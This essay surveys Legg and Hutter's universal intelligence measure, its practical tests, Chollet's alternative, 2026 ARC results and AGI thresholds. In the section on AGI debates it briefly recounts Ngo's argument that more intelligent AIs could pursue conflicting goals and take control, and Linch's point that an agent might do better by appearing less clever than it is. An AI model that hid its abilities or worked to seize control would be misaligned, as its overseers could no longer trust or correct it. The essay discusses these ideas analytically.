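Anyone who wants to rank agents across all computable environments has to weight the environments somehow. Decision theorists, including Dominitz and Manski, begin without weights, by rejecting any option that does no better than some alternative in every situation and worse in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this rule never eliminates an agent if all computable environments are possible, because whenever a rival does better in one environment, one can construct another that favours the original agent. Since there are infinitely many environments, all but a finite number must get tiny weights to keep the total finite. Occam's razor is easier to defend as a convention for choosing these weights than as a claim about the world.

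*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that any weighted sum also assumes the environments can be meaningfully compared and combined into a single number. People who think, like Gardner, that there are several intelligences may not accept this assumption.

### Attempts at a usable test

A related test, the C-test by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, already existed in 1998. It asks people or machines to continue letter sequences such as "a, d, g, j" (the answer is "m"). Its version of complexity is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Legg and Hutter liked the approach but objected that test-takers only predict and don't act. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the C-test in a version for "supraintelligence" that uses language models as a reference.

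Legg and Hutter suggested that their own measure could use either the same kind of complexity or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which also penalizes slow programs. Schmidhuber, Tom Schaul and Julian Togelius considered the Speed Prior again in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011).

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided calculating complexity by generating random programs and using each one as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so shorter programs come up more often and a plain average of the agent's scores already gives simpler environments more weight. Their reference machine was an extended version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. They stopped any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn. They also ran each program twice, once with its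 normal rewards and once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

They tested most agents on 10,000 samples, but used fewer for MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, because it was slow. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent came last. Above it came a program that only tracked the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. MC-AIXI came first, but it lost its lead in shorter trials because it learned slowly.

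Legg and Veness called the dependence on the reference machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem". They took some comfort from the fact that BF was the first and only machine they had tried. The ranking also stayed much the same when they changed details such as the number of symbols on the tape. That is encouraging, but these variants are all similar to BF. They didn't test a machine similar to the programming language Lisp, which they noted would favour environments based on lists, or one similar to Prolog, which would favour logical rules.

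Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a different test in 2010. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still get a score, though a longer test gives a more accurate one. They wanted it to work for animals, people and machines, so it has to take speed into account and select a manageable number of environments. They also required that random behaviour earn zero on average, and that an agent never get stuck where its actions don't affect its rewards.

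In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues tried a simplified version on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning. The player and two characters, Good and Evil, move between the cells of a small map. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, and both repeat a fixed pattern of moves. The player has to work out which character is which and where they will go next. Each test had 350 moves in total, across seven maps of three to nine cells.

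The people scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, so the test did measure something related to complexity. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

They had good reasons to doubt it. They had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and the programs that generated the maps could not produce every computable environment. Legg and Veness added that algorithms are well suited to random patterns of this sort. People also could not use most of what they know about the world. Ordinary IQ tests have a similar weakness. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence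 tests* (2011), Sanghi and Dowe wrote simple programs in 2003 that scored about as well as a human on them.

The tie between people and Q-learning could also be accurate. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that people might not have much more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. The experiment can't settle this, because it covered such a small part of the range of environments. Researchers still judge these tests by whether the results match their prior opinion of who is more intelligent. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted their test because people didn't clearly outscore Q-learning, while Legg and Veness were encouraged when their test ranked agents as they expected.

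Some recent work keeps the form of the equation but doesn't try to cover every environment. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy needs of intelligent systems, calls the original measure "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This sum can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights. IQ tests have the same problem, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

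## How has the definition been used in debates about AGI?

Writers on the dangers of advanced AI adopted Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition early, often without the formula. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), a chapter of an online book, advises people arguing over a word to stop using it and say what they mean. It lists the three features that Legg and Hutter drew from their 71 definitions, then offers their sentence as a replacement for "intelligence". *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, also uses the sentence and credits Legg and Hutter with finding that definitions converge on this idea. Their list gives this claim limited support, because fewer than half of its entries mention a goal.

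MIRI didn't mind that the definition was imprecise, and gave self-driving cars as a comparison. People have talked about them since the 1930s without settling whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as one, and the ambiguity did little to slow engineers.

Both pieces call the ability described in the definition "optimization power" and amend the definition to account for resources. The 2011 chapter uses the example of a hypothetical gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The recipient could achieve many more goals but would be no more intelligent, so the chapter divides optimization power by the resources used. MIRI does the same and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with naming the result "efficient cross-domain optimization".

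Legg and Hutter had deliberately left resources out of their definition. Dividing a system's power by the resources it uses is closer to ordinary usage but less suited to discussing AI risk. The harm a system could do depends on its total power, even if it wastes electricity, and a ratio could rank a weak, efficient system above a strong, wasteful one.

MIRI admitted that the amended version was still vague. In a footnote, it suggested fixing a standard set of preferences and environments and giving more weight to those that matter to people. For example, science would count for more than abstract art, and our solar system for more than the inside of a black hole. This weighting would replace Legg and Hutter's, which favors simple environments.

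### Ability, goals and consciousness

The definition is useful in arguments about risk mainly because it leaves out consciousness. MIRI liked it because it concerns performance that outsiders can measure. Whether an AI can replace human workers, or improve itself without help, depends on how well it performs, not on whether it is conscious. MIRI wanted to discuss machine consciousness separately from intelligence, but still thought it mattered, partly because developers might create and switch off millions of partly conscious systems that suffer.

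The definition also leaves open what an agent wants. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo argued in detail that AI could leave humanity as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His argument has four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will end up in control. Only the first step is about intelligence. If intelligence included wisdom or kindness, as it does for some of the cultures missing from Legg and Hutter's list, AIs much more intelligent than people would be much less likely to have goals that conflict with ours.

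Bennett says the definition endorses the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. That seems too strong. Under the definition, a highly intelligent agent with terrible goals is not a contradiction, but this doesn't show that anyone could build one or that training would tend to produce one. Ngo gave separate arguments about goals. Bennett's own theory does not separate intelligence from goals, on the grounds that a system's body already implies some goals.

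Ngo also reworded the definition as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and attributed this version to Legg. In June 2021 a forum user called Linch objected that the two versions differ. A child might complete a set of Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles in many intelligence tests, without any interest in them. The child does well at a cognitive task but is less clearly achieving a goal.

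Ngo replied that the change was a slight rephrasing for readers who don't know reinforcement learning. Since rewards come from the environment, each environment is already a task. The agent's body is also part of the environment, so the agent only sends it instructions. Someone who reads only the sentence could conclude that a physically stronger agent is more intelligent, and the word "cognitive" prevents this.

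This is a good account of the formula, but it also shows how much the sentence loses when it is quoted without the formula. In MIRI's version, an agent optimizes the world according to its own preferences, whereas the formula gives it no preferences except for reward. An agent that could earn rewards but doesn't care to gets a low score, so the measure doesn't fully separate what an agent can do from what it wants.

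Linch also objected that Legg and Hutter make intelligence beneficial by definition. An agent that can prove it is not very clever may win more trust and so do better than a cleverer one. Linch wanted to treat whether being smarter helps as an empirical question. Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful, but thought that defining intelligence by behaviour had been a good start while researchers were still wary of discussing AGI at all.

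### Chollet's rival definition

François Chollet, a researcher at Google, proposed the best-known alternative in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He quoted Legg and Hutter's definition as a summary of the field, and read "achieve goals" as referring to skill at particular tasks and "in a wide range of environments" as referring to generality and adaptation. Chollet kept the second part and argued that skill is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

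Developers can make a program skilled at a task without making it generalize well, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. Chollet's example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good response, and handles any new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, although it barely generalizes. OpenAI Five is a real example. It beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to win.

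Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience and how hard it is to generalize from that experience to the test. In simplified form, each task contributes:

**skill reached × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (priors + experience)**

If two systems reach the same skill at a task that is equally difficult for both, the one that needed a hundredth of the other's priors and experience scores a hundred times as high on that task.

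The formal set-up separates an "intelligent system", which trains on a task, from the "skill program" it produces, which then responds to new situations on its own. Legg and Hutter's agent combines the two. For a neural network that learns games, the intelligent system is the network design together with its training method, and the trained network is only a skill program.

Bennett writes that Chollet's definition "descends from Legg-Hutter", because both use Kolmogorov complexity and treat simplicity as a way to achieve generality. Chollet also assumes a fixed universal machine that runs all the programs, so the problem of choosing a reference machine remains.

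Chollet rejected the idea of one scale for every possible agent. He thought human minds were like human bodies, which are general enough to climb mountains and play basketball but useless in most of the universe. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet concluded that any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that the range of human tasks is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

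Legg and Hutter could object that Chollet's use of human tasks abandons their question, which was how to compare agents without assuming a species. But their own answer depends on a weighting that nobody has justified for the actual world. Both approaches involve a choice, and Chollet's is easier to understand. Chollet also claimed less for his definition, presenting it as a useful research tool rather than the one true definition.

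### The ARC tests in late 2026

Chollet's paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people have from birth or soon after.

Two harder versions have followed. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to explore and discover the goal as well as the rules. At its launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the organization behind the tests, reported that humans scored 100% and the best AI 0.26%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed:

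| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

The scores depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, but 99.9% with OpenAI's tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also needed a similar setup. It adds that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition, where entries have to run offline. The best team scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

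ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games, but Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games of this type efficiently. Few people would have predicted this result from the scores in March.

It is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's own sense. Counting moves measures experience within the game, but Chollet's formula also lowers a system's score for everything it knew beforehand. In the 2019 paper, he says that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. A language model trained on much of the internet arguably starts with far more than a sense of objects and small numbers. The games are new to the model, so this knowledge can't simply supply the answers, but it may well make the rules easier to guess.

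ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world. In June, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had raised the related worry that such a benchmark may only measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also said that a system could beat educated adults on knowledge and still score near the minimum on ARC's kind of reasoning. That was true of models tested on ARC-AGI-3 in June, but by September it was no longer true of the leading ones.

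### From a scale to a threshold

Legg and Hutter's measure can, in principle, rank two agents, but it doesn't set a threshold for AGI. Legg later helped to define one in *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other DeepMind researchers. It rates systems on performance and generality, with five levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who can write English.

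The same year, Legg wrote on social media that AGI meant beating "typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and that it was probably not far off. His version now includes the word "cognitive", which Ngo had added to exclude physical strength.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, replied in a newsletter post that this "dramatically moves the goal posts". In 2022 Marcus had proposed to Legg that AGI should be flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to human intelligence, and he did not recall Legg disagreeing. Marcus argued that nobody would buy a calculator that was just better than the average person at arithmetic, and that AGI should likewise do what people ask of it or recognize that it can't. Legg, by contrast, had suggested that sceptics were now demanding so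 much of AGI that most humans would fail their tests.

The charge of moving the goalposts doesn't apply to the 2007 definition, which describes a scale with no threshold. But Marcus is right that the definition changed. The new wording narrowed the range of environments from everything computable to what people typically do, and it didn't treat reliability separately.

Legg's standard is also higher than Marcus made it sound. Hardly anyone is at least average at virtually everything, so a system that met the standard would be more versatile than most people. Typical people can also do several of the things Marcus said AI couldn't do in 2023, such as coping with unusual situations on the road or answering questions about a film. Those failures were therefore reasons to doubt that AGI was close even under Legg's wording.

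In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues tried to make a human threshold measurable, using a well-educated adult as the standard. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are related, and weighted each at 10%. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and the ability to store new long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored somewhat under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

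This checklist is far easier to use than universal intelligence, and it shows where a model is weak. However, its equal weights are a convention, like Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. The psychology of human abilities doesn't imply that hearing should count as much as reasoning. The theory also describes how people differ from one another, so it may omit abilities that all people share but a machine lacks.

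### A continuum without scores

Legg and Hutter returned to their measure in 2026 in *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with others. The paper discusses what might come after human-level AI, which requires a scale that continues beyond people. It places three points on the scale. AGI is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do, and AIXI is at the end of the scale.

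At a minimum, the paper requires an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The ASI would do this in perhaps a tenth of the time. The date matters because people with better tools can do more, and a group with unlimited tools could in theory build an ASI and let it solve the problem.

The paper does not calculate a Legg-Hutter score for any person or machine, and says that its use of the score "is not literal". It uses the score to support the idea that intelligence varies continuously, which avoids having to say exactly where AGI ends and ASI begins. An incomputable measure is good enough for that purpose. But the measure doesn't show that the median human and the groups of experts are far apart on the scale, or even that they come in the expected order, because the order of two agents can depend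 on the reference machine. The paper's definitions of AGI and ASI are based on human performance, as Chollet recommended, and would still work without the formula.

The paper also raises the question of what to score. AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure rather than with the trained model. To compare it with a trained model, one should first give AIXI the same training data. This is close to Chollet's distinction between an intelligent system and a skill program, and it means that most published comparisons of AI models don't measure intelligence under either definition.

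Researchers who accept a human standard still disagree about whether AI has met it. In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that by reasonable standards AGI had already arrived. They pointed out that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. *From AGI to ASI* describes current models as superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough".

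Much of this disagreement is about how to treat uneven abilities. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up performance across environments, so strong performance in some can make up for failure in others. Legg's 2023 wording allows hardly any such compensation, because it requires a system to reach the typical human level on virtually every task. A model that proves new theorems but forgets what it learned the day before could score well on the formula and still fail the 2023 test.

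### Is prediction enough?

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) resumed the search for one definition that fits both humans and machines. Chen used the four requirements that Wang had borrowed from Carnap to compare six candidates, including reward maximization, the approach associated with Hutter. Chen objects that existing definitions are generally centred on humans and hard to use in actual comparisons. Universal intelligence is not centred on humans, but it is extremely hard to use. Chen also warns that words such as "broad" and "complex" make a definition imprecise if it relies heavily on them. By that standard, "a wide range" is a problem for Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but not for their formula, which specifies the range exactly.

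Chen's favourite among the six was the ability to predict, but that definition leaves out how predictions turn into behaviour or benefits. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to gain from those predictions. This resembles Legg and Hutter's approach. AIXI also combines a predictor with a planner that uses the predictions to collect reward, and "gain" needs a goal or a standard of value, just as "profit" did in the older definitions.

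Researchers already use a number called perplexity to measure how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words.

Some theory supports the idea that prediction provides much of what a general agent needs. *From AGI to ASI* describes training on huge amounts of text as a limited approximation of the universal predictor inside AIXI, and cites work that would shift most of AIXI's task onto that predictor. But it says a general agent would also need planning and decision-making, which perplexity doesn't measure.

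Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a model to act successfully, which can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity may therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity, which is a great advantage over universal intelligence. But someone has to choose the test text, and that choice can change how models rank, since one may predict legal contracts better and another computer code. The ranking of Legg and Hutter's agents can similarly change with the choice of reference machine.
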